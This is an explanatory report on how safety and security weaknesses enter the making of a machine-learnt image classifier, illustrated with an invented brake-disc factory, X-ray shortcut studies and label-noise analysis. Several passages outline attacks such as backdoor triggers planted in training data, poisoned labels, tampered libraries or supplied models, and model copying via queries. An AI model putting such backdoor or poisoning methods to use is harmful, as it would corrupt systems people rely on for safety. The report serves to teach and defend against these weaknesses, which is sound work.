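# Where safety and security vulnerabilities enter the making of a machine-learnt classifier

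## What are the steps that produce a classifier, and what counts as a vulnerability in them?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "fracture" or "no fracture" for an X-ray. To make a machine-learnt classifier, engineers collect examples whose classes have already been recorded. A training program then fits a rule to these examples, so no programmer has to write it. Industry uses such classifiers mostly on images and sometimes to predict when machines will need maintenance, according to *Security and Safety Aspects of AI in Industry Applications* (Doran, 2022), a discussion paper by an embedded-systems engineer for companies considering the technology.

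People use machine learning to build a classifier when they cannot write the rule down. An experienced inspector can spot a crack in a piece of metal but would struggle to state, pixel by pixel, what a crack looks like. So there is no full specification to check the finished program against. Its behaviour depends on the training examples, the training software and the computer that runs it, and any of these can contain a mistake or be attacked.

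The example throughout is an invented factory that makes brake discs for cars. A camera photographs every disc at the end of the line, and a classifier labels each disc as cracked or sound. The factory scraps or rechecks the discs labelled cracked and ships the rest.

### From labelled pictures to a sorting rule

The factory starts with photographs of discs, each with a label, meaning the class that someone has recorded for it. To the computer, a photograph is a long list of brightness values. A neural network, the kind of classifier that matters most here, turns that list into a verdict through layers of very simple units called artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂, … by weights w₁, w₂, …, adds up the products and a constant b, and typically replaces a negative total with zero:

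output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer skips the cut-off at zero and gives one number z for each class. A function called softmax then divides e^z for each class by the sum of e^z over all classes, which gives scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If a disc gets 1 for "cracked" and 2 for "sound", its scores are 0.27 and 0.73, and the classifier passes it. Softmax does not guarantee that 73% of discs with this score are sound, although engineers often read the scores as probabilities.

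Before training, the weights are more or less random and so are the verdicts. To improve them, the engineers need a measure of error, which they call the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score the network gave to the recorded class. If the label of the disc above is "cracked", its loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. If the network had given "cracked" a score of 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.11. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of ways to show that machine-learnt components are safe enough to use, describes the aim of training as producing a model that minimises this error.

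The usual method is gradient descent. For every weight, the training program works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

If a weight of 0.40 carries a signal of 0.50 into the "cracked" total, the slope for this loss is (0.27 − 1) × 0.50, or about −0.37. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises to about 0.44, and the same disc scores a little higher on "cracked". An algorithm called back-propagation computes the slopes for all the weights, working from the last layer to the first. The program repeats the step over the whole collection of photographs many times, which takes from hours to weeks by Doran's account.

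This procedure moves the weights towards values that reproduce the labels, even if the labels are wrong or the feature that predicts them is a smudge on the lens rather than a crack.

A network can also reproduce its training labels almost perfectly and still do badly on new discs. The engineers therefore keep some labelled photographs out of training, usually about 30% according to Doran, and use these held-out data to estimate how the classifier will perform. If they aren't satisfied with the result, they change the layers or the settings and train again. Doran thinks the number of rounds this takes depends largely on the engineers' intuition and experience.

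Ashmore and colleagues point out that machine-learning engineers use "validation" for the frequent checks the development team makes during training in order to tune it. In software engineering, the word means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. A plant manager who hears that the disc classifier "has passed validation" may well think it has been independently assessed, when the engineers mean that it passed the team's own checks during training.

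### What a 2% error rate does to 10,000 discs

The factory makes 10,000 discs a day, and 1% of them are cracked. The classifier has a miss rate of 2%, meaning that it passes 2% of the truly cracked discs as sound. It also wrongly rejects 2% of the sound ones. On an average day that gives:

| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked discs | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Sound discs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
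| Total | 296 | 9,704 | 10,000 |

Two cracked discs a day leave the factory, and the reject bin holds 296 discs, of which only 98, about a third, are cracked. The two error rates are the same, but there are 99 sound discs for every cracked one, so the sound discs rejected by mistake outnumber the cracked discs rejected correctly.

The 2% is invented but plausible. Doran writes, without citing a measurement, that the rate at which classifiers pass faulty products as good "commonly and stubbornly" sits between 0.5% and 5%. In the factory, that range would mean between one missed disc every two days and five a day. (Doran calls these errors false positives. Many engineers would call them false negatives, because they use "positive" for a disc that the test flags. The word "miss" avoids the confusion.) Doran concludes that error rates of this size confine classifiers to an advisory role. A manufacturer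 can reduce misses by rejecting more doubtful discs, but then loses money by throwing away more good ones.

### Three ways to divide the work

Doran divides the workflow by environment. The data set environment is where people gather and prepare examples, the modelling environment is the software that trains and validates the network, and the target environment is the hardware and software on which the finished network runs. Ashmore and colleagues divide it by activity, into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. The coarsest division is in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which gives classifiers and similar predictive systems a training stage and a deployment stage.

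| Work in the disc factory | Doran | Ashmore and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and label discs | Data set environment | Data management | Training stage |
| Choose a network and train it | Modelling environment | Model learning | Training stage |
| Check it on held-out photographs | Modelling environment | Model verification | Before deployment, with no stage of its own |
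| Run it on the line | Target environment | Model deployment | Deployment stage |
| Monitor and update it | No separate environment | Model deployment | No separate stage |

Each division suits its purpose. Two stages are enough for asking whether an attacker strikes while the model is being built or after it is finished, but too few for an engineer who wants to know which team should have caught a fault. Doran's scheme treats the processor and its memory separately, which matters because a sound model can still give wrong answers on a machine that computes it incorrectly. Only the four-stage scheme makes verification a separate stage. It also has arrows leading back to earlier stages. If a model fails its tests, the engineers go back to collect more data or train again. They may also use photographs from daily operation to build the next version, and new data can bring back a weakness that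 had been removed.

Some lists include more steps. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has separate parts for systems that keep learning in use and for the end of a system's life, when old models and data sets still hold information an attacker might want.

### Safety, security and integrity

Safety here means freedom from unacceptable harm, mainly harm from unintended failure. Security means protection against people who intend to make the system fail, leak information or stop working. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes industry standards for both. IEC 61508 covers the safety of electrical and programmable equipment, and IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems.

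In its basic guide to the first standard, IEC (2004) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or damage to people's health, whether direct or through damage to property or the environment. Functional safety is the part that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. A sensor that cuts the power before a motor overheats provides functional safety, but heat-resistant insulation on the same motor does not, although it guards against the same hazard. A classifier that diverts cracked discs resembles the sensor. Among the guide's examples of safety-related systems, decision-support tools whose errors affect safety are probably the closest match for the disc camera.

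IEC adds that determining safety requires considering the whole system and its surroundings. Two missed discs a day may be tolerable if an ultrasonic test follows the camera, but intolerable if the discs go straight into cars.

Both standards grade their requirements on a scale of four levels, but the scales measure different things. A higher safety integrity level in IEC 61508 means a lower likelihood of dangerous failure. The security levels in IEC 62443, according to IEC's overview of the series, match the countermeasures to the strength of a potential adversary. This difference matters for a classifier because its error rate can support a claim about accidents but is almost no evidence about attacks. A miss rate of 2% is an average over discs that nobody has selected. If an attacker discovers one kind of crack that the classifier always passes, and sends only discs of that kind, the miss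 rate on those discs is 100%, while the average over ordinary discs stays at 2%.

Even so, safety and security both depend on what Doran calls "high integrity" and treats as a requirement of both standards. Integrity here means that the data, the model and the computation are what they should be and that nothing has altered them. For example, a photograph of a cracked disc may be labelled "sound" because a tired inspector clicked the wrong button or because a bribed inspector mislabelled it deliberately. The training program receives the same numbers in either case and changes the weights in the same way. Test results also apply only to the set of weights that was tested, so if a memory fault or an intruder changes those weights, the factory is running a classifier that nobody has tested.

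Integrity is necessary for safety and security but doesn't guarantee either. An unaltered network, trained on correct labels and computed faithfully, will still miss some cracks, and a competitor may be able to copy it by querying it enough times.

The word "integrity" needs care, because "safety integrity" in IEC 61508 means the likelihood that a safety function will work when needed, which is closer to reliability. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), a technical report on using the two standards together, warns that different documents define even "safety", "security" and "risk" differently.

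"Vulnerability" has a narrow sense and a wide one. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) takes the narrow sense from the CERT Coordination Center, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of software flaws. In this sense, a vulnerability is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. The wide sense, which suits a report on both safety and security, is any weakness through which an accident or an attacker can make the classifier fail. A lens that slowly collects brake dust is a vulnerability in the wide sense even if no security policy mentions it. The two senses are closer than these definitions suggest, because the causes the paper lists include software defects, design decisions and changes in the environment, none of which requires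 an attacker.

### What attackers want and what they can reach

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by three goals. An attack on availability stops other people from getting timely and reliable service from the system, so that the line halts or the factory switches off the camera. An attack on integrity makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants, such as "sound" for a cracked disc. This sense of integrity is narrower than the one defined above, since it concerns only the outputs. An attack on privacy extracts information about the training data or the model. For the disc factory, information about the model is probably worth more, but for a hospital whose classifier learnt from patients' records, information about the training data could easily be worth more.

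The catalogue also lists six capabilities, which describe what an attacker can access or change. The last two columns of the table below show where each capability falls in the workflow and in the factory.

| Capability | What it means | Where it applies | In the disc factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker inserts or changes some training examples | Data collection | Doctored photographs in the image store |
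| Label limit | The attacker cannot set the labels of those examples | Labelling | The factory's own inspectors label the doctored photographs |
| Source code control | The attacker alters the learning software or a library it uses | Training | A tampered library that the engineers download |
| Model control | The attacker sets or changes the weights | Training, or the supply of a ready-made model | A network from a supplier, with hidden behaviour |
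| Testing data control | The attacker changes inputs to the finished classifier | Use | A mark on a disc before it reaches the camera |
| Query access | The attacker submits inputs and reads the answers | Use | Chosen pictures sent to the classifier, with a record of each verdict |

Label limit is listed as a capability, although it restricts the attacker. It is included because some attacks work in spite of it, using altered pictures whose labels look correct. "Testing data" in this catalogue means the inputs that arrive after deployment, not the held-out photographs that the engineers use for checking. None of the six capabilities covers the held-out photographs, although an attacker who could tamper with them might keep the engineers from noticing that the model is bad. Vassilev and colleagues also leave attacks on the computing platform to older cybersecurity taxonomies, so much of what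 Doran files under the target environment falls outside the catalogue.

A larger, deliberate omission is flaws in design or implementation that cause failures without an adversary, including inaccuracy. The basic guide to IEC 61508 has the opposite gap, because that standard does not cover precautions against unauthorised people who might damage a system's safety. But the standard's 2010 edition already requires engineers to consider malevolent acts when they analyse hazards. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a draft of the third edition that the British standards body put out for comment, keeps that requirement. It also calls for protective measures wherever an assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable cyber risk, but refers engineers to IEC 62443 and other security standards for the measures themselves.

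So neither the NIST catalogue nor IEC 61508 covers both safety and security. Doran discusses both, though in a short and informal paper, and NCSC asks designers to plan for a model that fails "either unintentionally or because of an adversary". The same guidance says a model's error rate could jump because of an attack, inputs unlike anything in the training data, or gradual drift in the data. Someone checking only the reject bin may not be able to tell which of these is responsible.

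### Where a weakness enters and where it shows

A weakness often enters at one stage and causes harm at another. Vassilev and colleagues observe that an attack on availability may begin during training, while its effects typically appear after deployment. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a trigger the attacker chose, and it is designed to span both stages. The attacker plants the trigger in the training examples, waits for the factory to train and install the classifier, and then puts the trigger on a real disc.

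Accidents can follow the same path. Suppose that in March an inspector mistakes hairline cracks for harmless scratches and labels those discs as sound. The engineers train the network in April and test it on held-out photographs that the same inspector labelled. The test therefore counts the network as correct when it passes a disc with a hairline crack, and the miss rate looks fine. In August a disc breaks on the road. The entry point was the labelling five months earlier, but because the failure appears in use, the engineers may look first at the camera, the lighting or the rejection threshold. If the factory responds by lowering the threshold, it will catch some of the hairline cracks but reject many more sound discs, and the March labels will still be in the data set when the engineers train the next version.

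## How can the choice of data make a classifier unsafe?

Even if the inspector in March had labelled every disc correctly, the classifier could still be unsafe, because it learns only from the discs that somebody chose to photograph. The collection may contain too few discs of some kind, or none of a rare and dangerous kind. It may also contain a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but not when the classifier is in use.

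In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) use the term "sampling bias" for data that do not sufficiently represent the real problem. They think some sampling bias is inevitable in most projects because developers rarely know the full range of real inputs.

### Why a bigger sample may not help

The engineers need pictures of cracked discs, which are easiest to find in the reject bin, where human inspectors have put the ones they caught. Inspectors catch wide cracks more easily than hairline cracks. If hairline cracks make up 30% of all cracked discs but only 10% of those in the bin, a sample of 100 discs from the bin will have about 10% hairline cracks, with a typical error of 3 percentage points. A sample of 10,000 will also have about 10%, with a typical error of 0.3 points. Chance error shrinks with the square root of the sample size,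 but the 20-point gap between the bin and all cracked discs stays the same however many discs the engineers take from the bin.

The bigger sample has more hairline cracks to learn from, about 1,000 instead of 10, which helps somewhat. But neither sample includes the faintest cracks, which no inspector has ever caught.

Gaps in real data often follow a pattern like this. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 columns that had missing values. They tried to predict whether each value would be missing from the rest of its row. For 91% of the columns, the predictions scored above 0.9 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of gaps found with the share of "missing" guesses that were right. A program that always guesses "missing" also scores high when nearly every value in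 a column is missing, so the 91% figure may somewhat overstate how predictable the gaps are. The tables held facts about people rather than photographs, but the reject bin works the same way, because whether a disc is in the collection depends on what its crack looks like.

### Groups with too few examples

The best-known measurements of this problem come from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which used photographs of faces. In two collections that researchers used to test face-analysis software, lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the first and 86.2% of the second. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first. Buolamwini and Gebru then assembled a more balanced collection, with photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and used it to test three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The highest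 error rate among the programs was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

If darker-skinned women are 4.4% of the people in a dataset, an error rate of 34.7% for them adds only about 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate, so a company that checked only the overall rate could easily have missed how often its product failed for them. The error rates are for products from 2018 or earlier and are now out of date.

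Doran attributes failures of this kind directly to the preponderance of white people in the data. That is plausible, but *Gender Shades* measured test collections and finished products, not the companies' training data. Cameras may also contribute, because manufacturers calibrate default settings for lighter skin, as Buolamwini and Gebru note. The right repair depends on the cause. If the disc factory's classifier does badly on discs with a black coating because it was trained on few of them, more photographs of such discs will help, but if the camera underexposes them so that the cracks vanish, the factory needs a better lamp.

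### A crack that occurs once in 50,000 discs

Some dangerous cases are so rare that a perfectly fair sample will probably contain one or none. Suppose one type of crack, which makes a disc shatter under hard braking, occurs once in 50,000 discs. The probability that a random sample of 50,000 contains none is

(1 − 1/50,000)^50,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

So there is a 37% chance that the engineers' training data contains no disc with the crack. Yet at 10,000 discs a day, the factory will produce one every five days on average, or about 73 a year.

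More data would help here, because the sample is fair but small. To have a 95% chance of at least one example, the engineers need about 150,000 discs, or fifteen days of output. But a network learns very little from one example. Collecting 100 would take about 500 days and require somebody to inspect about five million discs. These probabilities assume that the cracks occur independently. If they occur in bunches, such as from one bad batch of iron, a sample from five consecutive days is more than 37% likely to contain none.

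Testing is unlikely to expose the gap. If the engineers hold out 30% of 50,000 photographs, there is a 74% chance that the 15,000 held-out discs contain none of these cracks. Only one cracked disc in 500 is of this type, so missing every one of them raises a classifier's miss rate by at most 0.2 percentage points.

### Why training rewards a shortcut

Suppose the engineers photograph intact discs on the line but cracked ones on a blue mat in the quality laboratory. Every picture of a cracked disc then has some blue in the corner.

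The slope for a weight into the "cracked" total is again the score minus 1, times the signal that the weight carries. On a cracked disc that scores 0.27, a faint crack might send a signal of 0.1 and the bright blue mat a signal of 0.8:

slope for the crack = (0.27 − 1) × 0.1 ≈ −0.07

slope for the mat = (0.27 − 1) × 0.8 ≈ −0.58

The weight for the mat grows eight times as fast as the weight for the crack. The formula doesn't account for why a signal is present, so a real cause gets no advantage over a coincidence that predicts the label equally well. The mat also slows learning about the crack, because once the mat alone has pushed the score up to 0.99, the slope for the crack is only (0.99 − 1) × 0.1, or −0.001, and its weight hardly changes. On the line, where there is no mat, the network will pass many cracked discs as sound.

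Arp and colleagues point out that if most of the attacks in a computer security data set come from one part of a network, a classifier may learn to recognise addresses from that part instead of the attacks. They found such shortcuts in a fifth of 30 papers from leading security conferences.

### Pneumonia, COVID-19 and the marks of a hospital

The most detailed evidence on shortcuts comes from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

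A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays together had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 in Indiana. It also did worse on each half of its own test than on the whole, with 0.805 on Mount Sinai's pictures and 0.733 on NIH's. The mixture was easier because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia against 1.2% of the NIH ones, so it paid to recognise the hospital. (Part of the difference came from labelling, since the Mount Sinai labels counted possible pneumonia more liberally.)

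Zech and colleagues found that using the hospital alone, and ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. A rough calculation shows why. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the mixed test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. If we pair a random pneumonia case with a random other X-ray, the rule ranks the pneumonia case higher with a probability of about 0.92 × 0.80, or 0.74. Pairs from the same hospital are ties and count half, which adds about 0.12, for a total of about 0.86.

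A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, but covering the tokens would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, on average about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

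Researchers tested whether a difference in pneumonia rates between two hospitals causes networks to use a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia. They built five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each group, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
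|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the internal test gave a fair idea of performance elsewhere. As the rates became more unequal, the internal result improved but performance in Indiana did not. It is less certain that performance in Indiana fell, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.55 to 0.73 in the first row and 0.65 to 0.82 in the balanced one). Internal performance was significantly better than external performance in only three of the five comparisons that used the hospitals' natural pneumonia rates.

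A more extreme case occurred early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when several research groups took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another. This is the same mistake as with the blue mat in the disc factory. In an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Joseph Janizek calls it "worst-case confounding", because anything that distinguishes the sources also predicts the disease perfectly.

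In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a data set from 408 positive X-rays, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Their network did well on held-out X-rays but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. The same gap appeared with simpler networks, and when the test counted only the patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

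They also swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The odds of COVID-19 that the network gave to the positive one fell by a factor of about 280, and the odds for the negative one rose about a millionfold. Swapping random patches of the same size very rarely had as large an effect. This result comes from a single pair of X-rays, so it shows that the marker can dominate a classification but not how often it does.

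These systems may have caused little harm. Alex DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent, though several hospitals had installed at least one of them for purposes that remain unclear.

Testing a classifier at another hospital does not expose every shortcut, because some shortcuts work everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can tell a patient's sex even in X-rays from new hospitals, so if more men than women have the disease at both the old and new hospitals, a classifier can use sex to help predict it at both. Zech and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a classifier may learn to look for the chest tube that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. It would pass a test at any hospital where patients are treated this way, but miss people who arrive in an emergency department with a collapsed lung and no tube.

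Both teams' classifiers learnt shortcuts even though they started from a network that had already learnt general image features from ImageNet, a large database of everyday photographs. That network had only about seven million weights, so much larger pre-trained vision models may behave differently.

### Stating what the data must contain

Ashmore and colleagues name four properties that a data set should have, and the engineers can write a requirement for each before they take any photographs.

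| Property | What it demands | A fault in the disc factory |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The data match the intended use | Pictures of lorry discs for a line that makes car discs |
| Complete | The data cover the conditions of use and their combinations | All the cracked discs lie on a blue mat |
| Balanced | No class or feature is swamped by the others | 500 cracked discs among 50,000 |
| Accurate | Measurements and labels are right | A camera that is out of focus |

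Completeness is the hardest of these to check. Six disc models, five types of crack, four surface finishes and three kinds of lighting make 360 combinations, so 500 cracked discs provide an average of fewer than two for each. Ashmore and colleagues suggest searching the data for large empty regions, so that the system can at least flag inputs that fall in them. They still describe measuring completeness as an unsolved problem, and the search only covers features that someone has thought to list.

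If the engineers train the classifier on equal numbers of cracked and sound discs, its scores will reflect a population in which half of all discs are cracked. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that a disc is cracked. On the line, where there are 99 sound discs for every cracked one, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. The factory has to correct the scores or reset the threshold, or it will reject far too many sound discs. Copying rare examples is also a weak substitute for finding new ones, since every copy of a picture shows the same crack.

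### Making the missing examples

The factory can break discs on purpose, by heating and cooling them in a machine until they fail, instead of waiting 500 days for 100 shattering cracks. This is probably the best remedy for a known rare case. It doesn't help with cracks nobody has thought of, and it can create a new shortcut, because the machine may leave scorch marks that discs on the line won't have. The engineers should therefore run sound discs through a milder cycle that leaves the same marks, and photograph all the discs on the line. The balanced group in the pneumonia experiment supports this approach, since identifying the source doesn't help when cracks are equally common in every source.

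Synthetic pictures are cheaper still, and Doran notes an apparent assumption that many industrial users will have to generate their data artificially. They can do this with a simulation of discs, cracks and lamps, or with a second network that learns to imitate real photographs. The second network cannot learn what shattering cracks look like if its own examples include none. A simulation can draw any crack that an engineer can describe, but the drawing may be wrong. Ashmore and colleagues list another open problem, which is how to show that synthetic data fit the real conditions and not some quirk of the simulator. Arp and colleagues recommend synthetic data as one way to reduce sampling bias, but warn that they can introduce bias of their own. For example, if all the synthetic pictures show cracked discs and all the real ones show sound discs, the classifier can learn to detect signs of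 the simulator instead of cracks.

### Keeping a record of where each picture came from

Documentation lets engineers look for shortcuts before they train a classifier, though it does not supply missing examples. DeGrave and colleagues call for data sets to come with routine information about patients, hospitals and image processing. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the wards had scanners from different manufacturers, one of which stored its pictures with the colours inverted. A network could tell the two departments apart every time, and because their pneumonia rates differed, it could use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. Zech and colleagues noticed the inverted colours only when they looked through the pictures by hand.

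For the disc factory, a useful record would give the camera, lamp, date and place of each photograph, and how the disc was chosen. The engineers could then repeat the hospital calculation to see how well a rule that uses only the record predicts "cracked". With the blue mat, the place alone would predict every label correctly, so they would know that the collection was unusable.

If the record is incomplete, developers can test the pictures themselves. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later paper on COVID-19 X-rays, describes classifiers that each check for one kind of shortcut. It reports that differences in sharpness and contrast gave away the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public data set assembled by computer scientists, but not in three data sets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts for which nobody has built a check.

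## How do wrong labels arise, and what harm do they do?

A record of the camera, the lamp and the date does not show whether the disc's label is correct. Labels go wrong in several ways, and a fix for one kind of error may not help with another.

Slips, such as a tired inspector's wrong click, affect all kinds of disc more or less at random. The inspector in March, who mistook hairline cracks for scratches, made a systematic error because he repeated it on every similar disc. ImageNet also has systematic errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found a sidewinder labelled as a Saharan horned viper, a snake that looks almost identical to non-experts. The team confirmed the species by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

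Some photographs are ambiguous. A dark line may be a crack or a mark from the lathe, and competent inspectors will disagree about which it is. A single label does not record that doubt. An ultrasonic test of the disc itself might resolve it.

A label can also correctly record the wrong quantity, which makes it a proxy label. Suppose the factory labels a disc "cracked" if a customer returned it under warranty. The labels accurately record returns, but customers don't return every cracked disc, and they return some sound ones.

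### Health costs as a label for health needs

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program gave each patient a risk score. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

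The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but they trained the program to predict health care costs. Cost is a convenient label because many data sets include it and it needs no cleaning, as Obermeyer explains in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White ones. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Over the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses than White patients but cost only 12% more, because unequal access to care meant less was spent on them when they were ill. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

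Rechecking the labels would not have revealed this problem, because the recorded costs were correct. A larger sample would not have helped either, and more information about each patient can make the problem worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, explain why with the example of predicting crime from arrest records. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If where people live has little effect on whether they offend, that person is also less likely to offend again, but may well be more likely to be arrested again. A program that uses neighbourhood as an input will therefore predict arrests better but crimes worse.

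Their rule is to leave out an input if, after controlling for the other inputs, it correlates in opposite directions with the proxy and the true outcome. But developers usually have no data on the true outcome, so they have to rely on assumptions about how the proxy came about.

### Why 30 wrong labels can do more harm than 2,000

Let p be the true crack probability for a given photograph, meaning that a share p of all discs that look like this are cracked. Suppose the inspectors label a share a of cracked discs as sound, and a share b of sound discs as cracked. Then the share of these discs with the label "cracked" is

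q = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = (1 − a − b)p + b

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) gives the derivation. The classifier learns q because the training program has no information about the classes except the labels.

If the inspectors flip 20% of all labels at random, a and b are both 0.2 and q = 0.6p + 0.2. A disc with a true probability of 0.6 gets a score of 0.56, one with 0.4 gets 0.44, and one with 0.5 stays at 0.5. The scores move towards 0.5 but none crosses it, so 0.5 is still the best threshold for separating discs that are probably cracked from those that are probably sound.

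If they instead label 30% of the cracked discs as sound and make no other mistakes, q = 0.7p. A disc now reaches the threshold only if its true probability of being cracked is at least 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The classifier passes every disc with a probability between 0.5 and 0.71, although each is more likely to be cracked than not.

In the disc factory, hairline cracks make up 30% of all cracks, so an inspector who labels every disc with a hairline crack as sound mislabels the same number of discs. The effect is different again, because q is then zero for any photograph that could only show a hairline crack.

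| Labelling error | Wrong labels in 10,000 | What the classifier learns | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all labels flipped at random | 2,000 | 0.6p + 0.2 | No change |
| 30% of cracked discs, chosen at random, labelled sound | 30 | 0.7p | Passes discs with p between 0.5 and 0.71 |
| Every hairline crack labelled sound | 30 | 0 for hairline cracks | Passes every hairline crack |

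If the engineers know the error rates a and b, they can correct for random errors, even one-sided ones. If 30% of cracked discs were labelled sound and no sound discs were labelled cracked, they would lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) corrects for random errors by adjusting the loss instead. No threshold can separate discs with hairline cracks from flawless ones, because the classifier gives both the same scores.

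The reassuring result for random flips depends on several assumptions. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) requires that each label flips independently with the same probability, below one half, and that the errors don't change the mix of photographs. Tired inspectors probably mislabel faint cracks more often than wide ones, so the probability would not be the same for every label. An attacker would choose which discs to mislabel instead of flipping labels at random.

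Which error does more harm also depends on the threshold, and the result holds only for a threshold of 0.5. Missing a crack is worse than scrapping a good disc, so the factory might prefer to reject any disc with a crack probability above 0.1. With 20% of labels flipped at random, even a flawless disc scores 0.2, so a factory that kept its threshold at 0.1 would reject every disc. With the one-sided error, it would wrongly pass only discs with true crack probabilities between 0.1 and 0.14.

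Finally, the result assumes unlimited data. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) states this condition, and its guarantee covers only losses whose values for all the classes add up to a constant. The logarithmic loss does not have this property, though it also leads to q with unlimited data and a flexible enough network. With limited data, random flips do harm. In 10,000 discs, flipping 20% of the labels leaves 80 cracked discs and 1,980 sound ones labelled "cracked", so fewer than 4% of the "cracked" examples show a crack. Differences between discs also shrink to 0.6 of their true size, so the engineers need about 2.8 (1/0.6²) times as many photographs to measure them equally well.

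A large network may also memorise individual wrong labels. Stopping the training early helps. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) cites a proof that, with early stopping, a network with one hidden layer tolerates label error rates of up to 25% when there are two classes.

### How instructions get lost between companies

Carmakers need labelled pictures to train the software that recognises pedestrians and other vehicles, and several companies may take part in the labelling. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe, and sorted the problems raised into 18 types.

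| Dimension | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes; no feedback loop; privacy and compliance gaps; missing rare cases; selection bias; unsynchronised sensors |
| Accuracy | Wrong class; badly drawn boxes around objects; too much or too little detail; insufficient guidance; errors from human or automation bias |
| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators; ambiguous instructions; ignorance of the labels' purpose; misaligned hand-offs; limited review and logging; no common standards; mismatched labels across sensors |

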